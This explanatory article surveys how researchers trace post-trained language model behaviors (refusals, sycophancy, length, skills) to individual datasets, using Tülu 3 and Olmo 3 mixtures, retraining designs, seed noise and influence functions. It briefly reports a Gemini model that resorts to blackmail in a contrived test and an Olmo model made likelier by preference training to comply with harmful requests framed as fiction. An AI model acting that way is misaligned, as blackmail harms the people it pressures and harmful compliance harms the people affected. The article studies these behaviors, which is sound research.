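# Tracing the behaviors of post-trained language models to the datasets in their instruction and preference mixtures

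## What does it mean to trace a behavior to a dataset?

A large language model acquires its behavior in two phases. In pretraining, developers train it only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers train the base model on examples of an assistant responding to users. Finished assistants answer questions and decline some requests, and they vary in how readily they agree with users and how long their replies usually are. The post-training examples come from many separate datasets, or sources. The mixture is the set of sources used in one training stage, along with each source's share.

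Tracing a behavior to a dataset means finding which source in the mixture is responsible for it. Outsiders can try this only when a developer publishes the mixture, and few do. When Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) released *Tülu 3*, a family of assistants built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, none of the top 50 models on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena had publicly available post-training data. Much of the research therefore uses Tülu 3 and its relative Olmo 3, both from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the data from every stage from pretraining on, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

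### From base model to assistant

Olmo 3 is first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then midtrained on 100 billion tokens of selected material with a lot of mathematics, code and question answering. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data in midtraining: a sample of the Tülu 3 fine-tuning set, part of Flan (an older collection of language tasks recast as instructions), and thinking traces, in which a model works through a problem step by step. The "base model" has therefore already been trained on many exchanges with an assistant, and removing a dataset from a later stage does not undo any earlier training on the same data.

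Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Its data are prompts with example responses, and training raises the probability of each response given its prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D$ for the mixture, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for its example response, which is $|y|$ tokens long. The term $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the response's $t$-th token given the prompt and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to every token of the example responses.

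The loss is summed over tokens, so longer responses carry more weight. Lambert and colleagues found that common training software averaged the loss in a way that could weight every example equally regardless of length, and they switched to a plain sum, which weights every token equally. With that sum, a source with 10,000 responses of 2,000 tokens carries as much weight as one with 100,000 responses of 200 tokens, so the number of examples is only a rough guide to a source's share of the training.

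Preference training uses pairs: one prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model to people's choices. It then trains the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They start from the usual assumption that a labeler prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The model that best trades reward against drift has the form $\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Solved for the reward, this gives

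$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The normalizing term $Z(x)$ is intractable, but it depends on the prompt alone and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\{h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\}\big)\Big]$$

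$\mathbb{E}$ is the average, here over the pairs in $D$. The log-ratio $h_\theta(x,y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ measures how much likelier a response is under the model in training than under a reference model. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the SFT model, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the price of moving away from it. At the first step $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, both log-ratios are zero, and each pair has a loss of $\log 2$. Each update then raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. (Tülu 3 uses a variant that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response.)

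The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, so a trait they share largely drops out. As a result, the same kind of text can harm a model in SFT and help it in DPO. For example, further SFT on thinking traces from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B made Olmo 3 worse. Ettinger and colleagues then built 200,000 pairs with Qwen3 32B's output as the chosen response and the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B's as the rejected one, and DPO on these pairs improved Olmo 3 on many benchmarks.

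The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes its own answers and a program checks them. For mathematics, Olmo 3's checker returns 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise; for code, it runs tests. Olmo 3 also includes open-ended chat at this stage, with a language model as judge. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 uses about 105,000 prompts here, and the dataset contains no responses to imitate. This complicates tracing because, as *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out, changing one training item changes the model, which then generates different data for the rest of the run.

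### What a mixture looks like

The SFT mixture for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think 7B, has 2,268,468 examples.

| Category | Sources (examples) | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math and science | OpenThoughts3 math (752,997), OpenThoughts3 science (99,269), SYNTHETIC-2 (104,569) | 956,835 | 42.2% |
| Code | Python Algorithms (466,677), Nemotron code (113,777), OpenThoughts3 code (88,900) | 669,354 | 29.5% |
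| Chat and precise instructions | Persona instructions (223,123), other precise instructions (135,792), WildChat (83,054), OpenAssistant (6,800) | 448,769 | 19.8% |
| Multilingual | Aya (98,597) | 98,597 | 4.3% |
| Safety | WildJailbreak (41,100), WildGuardMix (38,315), CoCoNot (10,227) | 89,642 | 4.0% |
| Other | TableGPT (4,981), questions about the model's identity (290) | 5,271 | 0.2% |

Ordinary conversation from WildChat, a collection of real users' exchanges with a chatbot, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote, makes up only 4 percent of the examples. The largest source, OpenThoughts3, is less varied than its 753,000 examples suggest, because each math problem appears up to 16 times with different solutions. If most repeats survived filtering, it may cover fewer than about 50,000 distinct problems.

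### Three meanings of "source"

The dataset names in such a table mostly identify the source of the prompts, not of the responses. Tülu 3 uses 100,000 WildChat conversations with their original replies from OpenAI's GPT-4. Olmo 3 Think uses WildChat prompts but replaces the replies with new ones from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, so the WildChat data in the two mixtures share users' questions and little else. The responses in Olmo 3 Think's precise-instruction data and most of its math and code data come from another model, QwQ-32B.

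Preference data add a third party, the labeler. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, supplies prompts to both the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 families. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues sampled responses to each prompt from four models and had GPT-4o rate each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the response with the highest mean rating as the chosen response and a random lower-rated one as the rejected response. Olmo 3 Think uses no judge at this step, because the stronger Qwen model's response is always the chosen one.

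Two datasets can thus differ in prompts, response author and labeler at the same time, and simply comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered. Holding one of these fixed narrows the possibilities. Lambert and colleagues kept the prompts of three preference datasets, regenerated the responses and labels with their own pipeline, and got better models. The prompts can't explain that gain, but the new responses, the new labels or both could. For some behaviors, the response author seems to matter most. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines a version of Google's Gemini whose only post-training was SFT. The model confuses dates and resorts to blackmail in a contrived test, and the paper attributes both behaviors largely to the teacher model that wrote the SFT responses.

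### Cause, resemblance and timing

Suppose a model flatters its users and its mixture contains WildChat. The causal question is how much the model would flatter them had WildChat been absent, or had another author written its responses. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, give the general form for a single training example, and it carries over to a whole source:

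$$I=\mathbb{E}\left[B(\theta^{\text{cf}})-B(\theta_D)\right]$$

$B$ is the measured behavior, $\theta_D$ is the model trained on the actual data, and $\theta^{\text{cf}}$ is the counterfactual model that the same procedure would have produced from the altered data. The average is over randomness in training, such as the order of the examples. If removing a source gives a negative $I$, the source supported the behavior. The most direct way to answer this question is to retrain without the source, which is called the leave-one-out approach.

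What it means to trace a behavior to a dataset depends on how the behavior is measured, how the data are altered, and how the model is trained. Li and colleagues studied a clothing-image classifier small enough to calculate the effects of altering the data exactly. Even without approximation error, ranking the training examples by the effect of removing each one gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving each one extra weight. Two methods that rank the data differently may therefore both be right, because they may be measuring different effects.

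One reason to trace behaviors to whole sources is that retraining once for each of two million examples is infeasible. Another is that complex behaviors may not come from individual examples. *DebugLM* (2026), a method for training models to name the dataset behind an answer, assumes that such behaviors usually emerge from the overall character of one or more datasets and seldom from isolated samples. However, if two sources would each suffice to produce a habit, removing either one alone leaves the habit in place, so neither appears responsible. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), which examines what image generators would produce if a given data source did not exist, found images that no single source accounts for.

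The behavior $B$ also needs a definition that a program or a judge model can apply. Four kinds recur in this literature:

- Skills: the share of correct answers on tests such as GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs), or of instructions obeyed on IFEval, where a program can check demands like a fixed number of paragraphs.
- Refusals: the share of harmful requests that the model declines, alongside the share of harmless ones it declines (over-refusal).
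- Sycophancy: how often the model drops a correct answer under pushback, sides with an opinion the user has stated, or validates the user where advice should challenge them.
- Length: the number of words or tokens in a response, ideally next to a quality score that corrects for length, since human and model judges both tend to favor longer answers.

The rate at which a model changes its answers can be a misleading measure of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, note that this rate depends on both how strongly a suggestion influences the model and how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. A training stage that only makes the model more confident will therefore appear to reduce sycophancy.

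Finding data that resemble a behavior takes much less compute than estimating which data influenced it. For flattery, one can search the mixture for flattering replies, or compare the model's internal activations on training examples with those on flattering output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds in a search of the second kind but explicitly does not claim that it measures influence, since that would require estimating what retraining would do. Research on how models learn facts shows that resemblance and influence differ. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that BM25, a plain keyword search, was better than gradient-based scores at finding documents that state a fact, but that documents that do not state it can still influence the model's prediction. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*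 (2026) observes that training on contrasting examples can also make an answer more likely, so helpful examples need not look similar to it.

The same gap between resemblance and effect appears with habits. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the midtrained Olmo 3 on a 1 percent sample of its SFT data and got a model that often used bold type. When they deleted every bold marker from the training documents and trained again, the share of answers with bold type did not fall, even though the markers resembled the habit about as closely as data can. They tentatively suggest that midtraining had already put such habits in place, as parts of an assistant persona that almost any SFT data would elicit. This was a cut-down training run, however, and refusal behaved differently.

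The other substitute for causal evidence is timing. When checkpoints are public, anyone can measure a behavior after each training stage and see where it appears. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) did this for the Instruct version of Olmo 3 and found that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Such a result narrows the search to one stage, but a stage combines dozens of sources with a new loss and new settings, and it may only bring out what the model learned in an earlier stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates the question of when sycophancy emerges from the question of why. It uses checkpoints to study when, and to study why, it scores each dataset by how strongly the data activates an internal direction linked to sycophancy. The paper calls these scores suggestive, not causally definitive.

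Once a behavior has been traced to a training stage, finding the datasets responsible takes a further step. Ai2 describes a case in which preference training had made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests, for instance when they were presented as part of a fictional story. Comparing the checkpoints before and after DPO was enough to establish this, but the interpretability company Goodfire had to examine the preference data itself to trace part of the change.

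## How does retraining measure what one dataset contributes?

Researchers measure what a dataset contributes by training the same starting model on two mixtures that differ in that dataset and comparing the resulting behavior. The measured contribution depends heavily on which two mixtures they compare. Let $f(M)$ be the average value of a behavior, such as the percentage of harmful requests the model refuses, over many training runs on mixture $M$. There are four common designs.

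| Design | Effect | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $f(M)-f(M\setminus s)$ | All other sources in the full mixture |
| Add-one-in | $f(M_0\cup s)-f(M_0)$ | A small base mixture $M_0$ |
| Single source | $f(\{s\})-f(\varnothing)$ | Only the starting model |
| Swap | $f((M\setminus s)\cup s')-f(M)$ | All other sources and, if $s'$ is as large as $s$, the length of training |

Here $M\setminus s$ is the mixture without source $s$, and $f(\varnothing)$ is the behavior of the starting model with no further training. Training settings and tests stay the same throughout. A positive leave-one-out effect means the source raises the behavior, so the sign convention is the opposite of the one for $I$ in the previous section.

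Leave-one-out, add-one-in and single-source tests all measure what a source $s$ adds to a background $B$, computed as $f(B\cup s)-f(B)$. The background is the rest of the full mixture in a leave-one-out test, a small mixture in an add-one-in test, and empty in a single-source test. If a source added the same amount to every background, all three tests would give the same result, and researchers could use whichever needed the least compute.

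Leave-one-out retraining measures how a finished model would have behaved without a source, which is usually the question. It takes a lot of compute because every run uses nearly the whole mixture. Add-one-in takes much less. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues added up to 100,000 examples from one category to a base of 100,000, so each run used less than a tenth as much data as the final mixture. In single-source tests, much of any source's apparent effect comes from teaching the base model to answer questions at all. Comparing two single-source models removes that shared effect.

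A swap shows how two sources differ, but not how much either contributes. If both teach the same habit equally well, the swap effect is zero. Swaps are most useful when only one component changes, such as the responses to a fixed set of prompts.

### Controlling for size

Removing a source also changes the rest of the training. Developers usually train for a fixed number of passes over the data (two for Olmo 3's SFT), so a smaller mixture means fewer updates. The share of every other source rises from $p_i$ to $p_i/(1-p_s)$, where $p_s$ is the share of the source removed. OpenThoughts3 math makes up a third of the examples in the Olmo 3 Think 7B mixture. Without it, training would be about a third shorter by example count, code would rise from 29.5 to 44.2 percent of the mixture, and safety data from 4.0 to 5.9 percent. If the model then refused more requests, the math data might have been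 suppressing refusals, but the larger share of safety data could also explain the change.

One control is to remove the same amount of data at random from the whole mixture. The comparison is then

$$f(M\setminus R)-f(M\setminus s),$$

where $R$ is a random sample as large as $s$. Both models train for equally long, so length can't explain the difference. The shares of the other sources still differ, however, because random removal thins every source evenly.

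Another control replaces the source with neutral filler. This keeps the amounts and shares of the other sources fixed, but the result depends on the filler, as in any swap. No control avoids both problems, because shares must add up to 100 percent. Removing a source either increases the other sources' shares or requires adding something new in its place.

Ettinger and colleagues used filler to test sources for midtraining. In one short run, they compared 10 billion tokens of web text with a mixture of the same size, half web text and half multiple-choice questions that a model had written from Reddit discussions. The questions raised the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, from 55.6 to 58.8, and lowered GSM8K from 22.4 to 21.2. These are the effects of replacing half of the web text with Reddit questions. In a larger test, with the total held at 100 billion tokens, the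 base model scored higher on every measure when the mixture included instruction data and thinking traces than when it didn't.

The web-only baselines also show why runs should be matched in length. The 5-billion-token run scored 7.9 on HumanEval, and the 10-billion-token run scored 16.0. Some of that difference may come from the runs starting at different checkpoints, but comparing a new source with the wrong baseline could still attribute to it a gain or loss of about eight points that it didn't cause. The published table of add-one-in tests for Olmo 3's SFT has no size-matched baseline, so the gains include whatever any 100,000 extra examples would have brought.

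It isn't obvious whether to match datasets by their number of examples, tokens or distinct prompts. In the preference experiments for Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues got better models as they added pairs with new prompts, but average performance hardly changed when they expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining responses to the same prompts. Two datasets with the same number of pairs can therefore improve a model by very different amounts.

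Random controls also help test methods for choosing examples from a source. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and scored each training example for signs of real reasoning, such as backtracking. Training on the 15,607 highest-scoring examples gave an average accuracy of 69.5, the same as training on the full pool of 62,562. Training on 15,607 examples drawn at random gave 69.0, so selecting by score made little difference. Without this control, the match with the full pool would have looked like evidence for the score.

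### Redundant and complementary sources

Suppose a mixture contains two safety datasets, A and B, that teach much the same thing. The model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests after training on both, 88 percent after training on either one alone, and 40 percent after training on neither.

- The leave-one-out effect of each dataset is $90-88=2$ points.
- The add-one-in effect of each, starting from the mixture with neither, is $88-40=48$ points.
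- Removing both at once lowers refusals by $90-40=50$ points.

The leave-one-out effects sum to 4 and the add-one-in effects to 96, but the joint effect is 50. A developer who saw only the leave-one-out results might drop both datasets as nearly useless and lose more than half of the model's refusals.

The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, splits the joint effect between the sources. It averages what a source adds over every order in which the sources could join the mixture:

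$$\phi_s=\sum_{B\subseteq M\setminus s}\frac{|B|!\,(K-|B|-1)!}{K!}\,\big[f(B\cup s)-f(B)\big]$$

$K$ is the number of sources in the mixture and $|B|$ is the number in the background. Two datasets can be added in two orders. Dataset A adds 48 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25. B's is also 25, and the two values sum to 50, the total gain from adding both datasets.

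That makes the Shapley value a fair way to divide credit, but a poor guide to what will happen if someone removes a dataset. Consider two datasets that work only together: refusals are 90 percent with both, 42 with either and 40 with neither. The leave-one-out effect is now 48 and the add-one-in effect 2, yet the Shapley value is still 25. Removing one dataset costs 2 points in the redundant case and 48 in the complementary case, and the Shapley value does not distinguish them. What does is the interaction,

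$$f(\{A,B\})-f(\{A\})-f(\{B\})+f(\varnothing),$$

where $\varnothing$ now means the mixture with neither dataset. It is $-46$ for the redundant pair and $+46$ for the complementary one.

Exact Shapley values need a training run for every subset of sources. For the 16 sources in the Olmo 3 Think 7B mixture, that would be 65,536 runs, compared with 17 for leave-one-out. A practical compromise is to remove related sources together, such as all the safety data, and then remove each one separately. Redundancy is a particular concern for open datasets because many share prompts or response authors.

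The same problem arises within a source. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines the leave-group-out effect as the change after removing a set of examples and retraining. The usual way to estimate it is to score each example separately and add the scores. For near-duplicates, this sum overstates the benefit of adding the group and understates the effect of removing it, as with datasets A and B. According to *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), many practical methods still use such sums because they make it simple to rank examples and select the top ones.

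Heo and colleagues add a term to the sum for each pair of examples, based on whether the two push the measured behavior in the same direction. Across six combinations of datasets and small models, the corrected estimates matched the results of actual retraining better than the plain sums. They also show that, for classifiers, similar examples tend to be redundant when they have the same label and complementary when they have different labels. By analogy, a set of refused harmful requests and a set of answered requests that only sound harmful might be complementary, because it takes both to show the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer.

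In real mixtures, too, a dataset's effect can depend on the other data in the mixture. Lambert and colleagues published average scores for 14 candidate preference mixtures for Tülu 3, ranging from 60.54 to 62.27. Adding pairs built on WildChat prompts that they had not used in SFT raised the average of a small mixture from 61.59 to 61.76, but lowered that of the best mixture from 62.27 to 61.55. They left these 82,783 pairs out of the final mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model (8B) but included them for the 70-billion-parameter model (70B).

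The unused WildChat prompts appear to help a small mixture and to be redundant or harmful in a larger one, but these differences may be due to chance. Two rows of the same table appear to list identical ingredients, with averages of 62.27 and 61.25. That may be a misprint, or the two mixtures may differ in a way the table doesn't record. If they are the same mixture trained twice, chance alone changed the average by more than the WildChat pairs did in either comparison.

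### How much does the same training vary?

A training run depends on a random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes the result of one run as the expected result plus noise. In the notation used here,

$$\hat f(M,\xi)=f(M)+\varepsilon(M,\xi),$$

where $\xi$ is the randomness of the run and the noise $\varepsilon$ averages to zero. One run supplies the scores on every benchmark, so the errors on different benchmarks are correlated. A bad run can lower many scores together, and averaging over benchmarks does not remove such an error.

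Lambert and colleagues repeated Tülu 3's SFT with different random seeds. The average score ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 for the 8B model and from 70.0 to 72.6 for the 70B model. The range of three to five runs is typically about two standard deviations, which suggests a standard deviation near 0.15 points for the 8B model and 1.3 for the 70B model. Both estimates are rough, and two models are too few to conclude that larger models' scores vary more between seeds.

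Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a much larger spread. They trained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, and got accuracies of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. Every data effect they had measured in a single run was smaller than this 7.7-point range, and they withdrew five conclusions. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but with only three runs its 95 percent confidence interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

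Most of the drop in the low run came from logic questions, where the model scored 35.6, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 in the other two runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute such swings to a shift from answering "true" to answering "unknown", not to a change in ability. The model also followed instructions less well in the low run, leaving out the requested answer line in 41 percent of its responses, compared with 10 and 3 percent in the others. If about one run in three fails like this, two runs of the same training will include exactly one failure 44 percent of the time, and comparing them will then show a false difference of about eight points.

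*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) also found occasional failures when it varied the amount of supervision in a compositional task. Performance seemed to level off and then jump with one seed, but the plateau disappeared with three seeds per setting. Two of the 24 runs failed to learn the task despite low training loss. Both were at the lower amounts of supervision, where results also varied most. This complicates leave-one-out tests, because removing data may change how much results vary between runs as well as their average.

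*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) accounts for randomness between training runs by measuring how removing data changes the whole distribution of results over repeated runs. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* describes this approach as making the randomness part of what is being explained. The approach makes sense for safety data, because a dataset might barely change the average refusal rate but prevent the one run in ten that comes out badly.

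The noise also depends on the behavior:

- **Harmful answers.** In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the instruction dataset Dolly had a harmfulness score anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.
- **Cognitive biases.** *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) trained models on the same instruction data with three seeds. For some biases, certain seeds gave scores near zero and others much higher ones, but the averages over seeds followed stable patterns.
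- **Standard language tests.** *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) used five seeds. The variance of the accuracy was 12.83 on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, and 0.07 on QQP, which is about spotting duplicate questions. These correspond to standard deviations of about 3.6 and 0.3 points.
- **Length and language.** The three Greek models that differed so much in accuracy had typical reasoning lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words, and all three reasoned in Greek.

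Some fine-tunes vary little from run to run. *PRISM* (2026), which compares post-training methods, reports three SFT runs from the same checkpoint with an average score of 82.31 and a standard deviation of only 0.10. Even so, an apparent advantage of 0.34 points on one arithmetic test disappeared when the comparison used all three seeds. The noise measured in one project is therefore a poor guide to the noise in another.

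Testing adds its own noise, because models usually sample their answers at random. Ettinger and colleagues evaluated each of 14 finished models three times and reported the average standard deviation for each benchmark. It was 1.48 points on GPQA (difficult science questions), 1.24 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, 0.88 on IFEval, 0.46 on HumanEvalPlus, 0.25 on the competition mathematics test MATH and 0.22 on MMLU. No one retrained a model for these figures, so they are a lower bound on the noise in a leave-one-out test. If each trained model goes through the test $r$ times, the total variance is

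$$\sigma^2=\sigma_{\text{train}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{r}.$$

Repeating the test shrinks only the second term, and reducing the effect of training noise takes more training runs.

### What size of effect can a test detect?

Suppose an experimenter trains $n$ models on each of two mixtures and the runs have standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between the two averages has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. With one run per mixture, a difference has to exceed about $2.8\sigma$ before it is significant at the usual 5 percent level. For a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the effect must be at least

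$$\Delta_{\min}\approx(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\approx\frac{4.6\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

This treats the noise as bell-shaped and $\sigma$ as known, both of which are generous assumptions for language models.

| Training | Estimated $\sigma$ | 1 run per mixture | 3 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT, 8B | 0.15 | 0.7 points | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, 70B | 1.3 | 6.0 points | 3.4 | 1.9 |
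| Greek reasoning, 35B | 4.4 | 20 points | 12 | 6 |

If the 8B estimate also holds for preference training, the 0.17-point gain from adding unused WildChat pairs to the small mixture is within the noise, while the 0.72-point loss in the best mixture is probably real. But if the two seemingly identical rows are repeated runs, they imply a standard deviation of about 0.7. A difference would then have to be about 2 points to be distinguishable from noise, which is more than the 1.73 points between the best and worst of the 14 mixtures. Redundancy would produce this kind of reversal, but the table cannot establish that the reversal is real.

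Selection makes the reversal even less reliable. The mixture that scored 62.27 is the best of 14, and the best of many noisy results is usually lucky. If all 14 mixtures were equally good, the top score would still be about 1.7 standard deviations above the true average. Almost anything added to the winning mixture would then appear to make it worse, because the next run is unlikely to be as lucky. Retraining the winning mixture with new seeds would correct for this.

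Leave-one-out studies have a similar weakness when they use a single run of the full mixture as the baseline for every source. If that run scores unusually high by chance, every source appears to help, and the reverse happens if it scores unusually low. Extra baseline runs are especially useful because they improve every comparison.

A finding of no effect needs as much care as a positive one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude from their random-subset control that data selection does nothing. The selected and random subsets differed by half a point, with a single score reported for each. By their estimate of the noise, the 95 percent interval around that difference is about 12 points either way. The experiment removes the evidence that selection helped, but it can't rule out a useful benefit. They calculate that reliably detecting an effect of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs per condition,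 and an effect of 3.2 points about 40.

A single run is enough to detect a very large effect. When Ettinger and colleagues added persona-based instructions to their small base mixture, IFEval rose from 35.7 to 70.4, far more than noise could plausibly explain. Such effects are easiest to see on benchmarks for the skill a dataset targets, because averaging over many benchmarks dilutes them. Tülu 3's judge-model comparison, for example, reports twelve benchmarks, so a five-point gain on one of them would raise the average by only 0.4 points.

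A well-chosen benchmark can also partly make up for having few retraining runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compared how widely different models' scores spread on a benchmark with how much scores fluctuate during training. The ratio of spread to fluctuation predicted well whether a ranking of small models would hold for larger ones ($R=0.79$), but neither quantity did so alone. A noisy benchmark can still be useful if the dataset has a large enough effect on its scores.

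Experimenters can sometimes reduce the noise by pairing runs. The two models in a pair share a seed, so some of their random variation cancels. If the paired results have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ instead of $2\sigma^2$. *LoRIF* (2026) pairs runs to measure the effect of single training examples on a small GPT-2 model. For each of 50 seeds, it compares one model trained on all the data with 50 models that each lack one example, for a total of 2,550 runs. Models with the same seed share their initialization and data order. Removing a whole source changes nearly every batch, so pairing probably helps less there.

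Retraining can also work without paired seeds if there are enough independent runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* used unpaired seeds and found that the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing single examples from a small network's training data approached 90 percent once the number of seeds reached the hundreds. Removing a whole source should usually have a larger effect than removing one example and so need fewer runs, but each run of a language model takes far more compute.

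An option that takes less compute is to use each run in several comparisons. The one accuracy effect that survived in the Greek study came from 15 separately trained models, which the researchers grouped by whether training had included a particular second phase. The groups differed by 6.9 points, and random grouping would produce a difference that large with probability 0.0008.

With 16 sources, four leave-one-out runs per source plus four runs of the full mixture take 68 runs, and each estimated effect has a standard deviation of $0.71\sigma$. If each of the 68 runs instead used a random half of the sources, each source's effect could be estimated by comparing the 34 runs that included it with the 34 that didn't. Training noise would then contribute only about $0.24\sigma$ to each estimate, though interactions between sources would add some scatter. Each estimate would also be the source's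 average effect across many half-sized mixtures, which can be far from its leave-one-out effect when sources are redundant.

Repeating only the fine-tuning also leaves the base model fixed, which is appropriate for explaining one particular assistant but not for general claims about a dataset. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) pretrained a model with seven seeds and fine-tuned each version with 14 seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9 percent of the variation in how well the fine-tuned models generalized, so rerunning only the fine-tuning would have missed most of it.

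## Can responsible data be found without retraining for each dataset?

Leave-one-out retraining needs at least one run for every source, so a common alternative starts from a single trained model. Researchers give each training example an attribution score, which estimates how much the example contributed to a behavior. They average or add up the scores by source, remove the highest-ranking sources or examples, and retrain once to see whether the behavior weakens. As a control, they do a second run with an equally large random sample removed instead.

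Averages and totals can rank sources differently. If one source has 200,000 examples with an average score of 0.1 and another has 1,000 with an average of 5, the first has the lower average but the higher total, 20,000 against 5,000. The total is the better guide to the effect of removing a whole source. Both averaging and summing smooth out errors in individual scores. In a study of Olmo 3's pretraining data, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues found the scores of single documents too noisy to show which parts of the corpus support which abilities, so they combined the scores by category of text.

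Four kinds of score are in use, and they rest on quite different assumptions.

### Gradient scores

Gradient scores estimate how a behavior would change if one example counted slightly more in training. The classic version is the influence function, which comes from robust statistics. Suppose training minimizes the average loss over $N$ examples, and an experimenter gives example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best-fitting weights $\theta$ shift a little, and so does any smooth function $g(\theta)$ that stands for the behavior. The rate of change at $\epsilon=0$ is

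$$\mathrm{inf}(z)=-\nabla g(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$ lists how the loss on $z$ changes with each weight, and training on $z$ moves the weights in the opposite direction. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over the whole mixture. Multiplying the gradient by $H^{-1}$ allows large moves only in directions where that loss is nearly flat, and $\nabla g$ converts the change in weights into a change in behavior. Removing an example corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/N$, so the sum of a source's scores, divided by $N$, estimates its leave-one-out effect.

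The function $g$ has to be differentiable, and a refusal rate counted by a judge model isn't, so researchers usually substitute the log-probability of a fixed response, such as a particular refusal. The score then applies to that specific wording and may not reflect the broader behavior.

For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. An approximation called EK-FAC makes the calculation feasible, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of $H$ from two small matrices, the covariance of the layer's inputs and the covariance of the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of $H$ would have $2.8\times10^{14}$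 entries if stored in full, while the two small matrices have 34 million in total. EK-FAC then corrects the scale of the approximation along each of its eigenvectors.

After that, $\nabla g^{\top}H^{-1}$ has to be computed only once per behavior, and each example's score is the dot product of this vector with the example's gradient. Computing those gradients takes the most compute. Rosser and Lee needed about two hours on eight H200 GPUs to score the 25,000 examples in their cut-down Olmo 3 experiment. If the time grows in proportion to the data, the full mixture would take roughly 1,450 GPU-hours.

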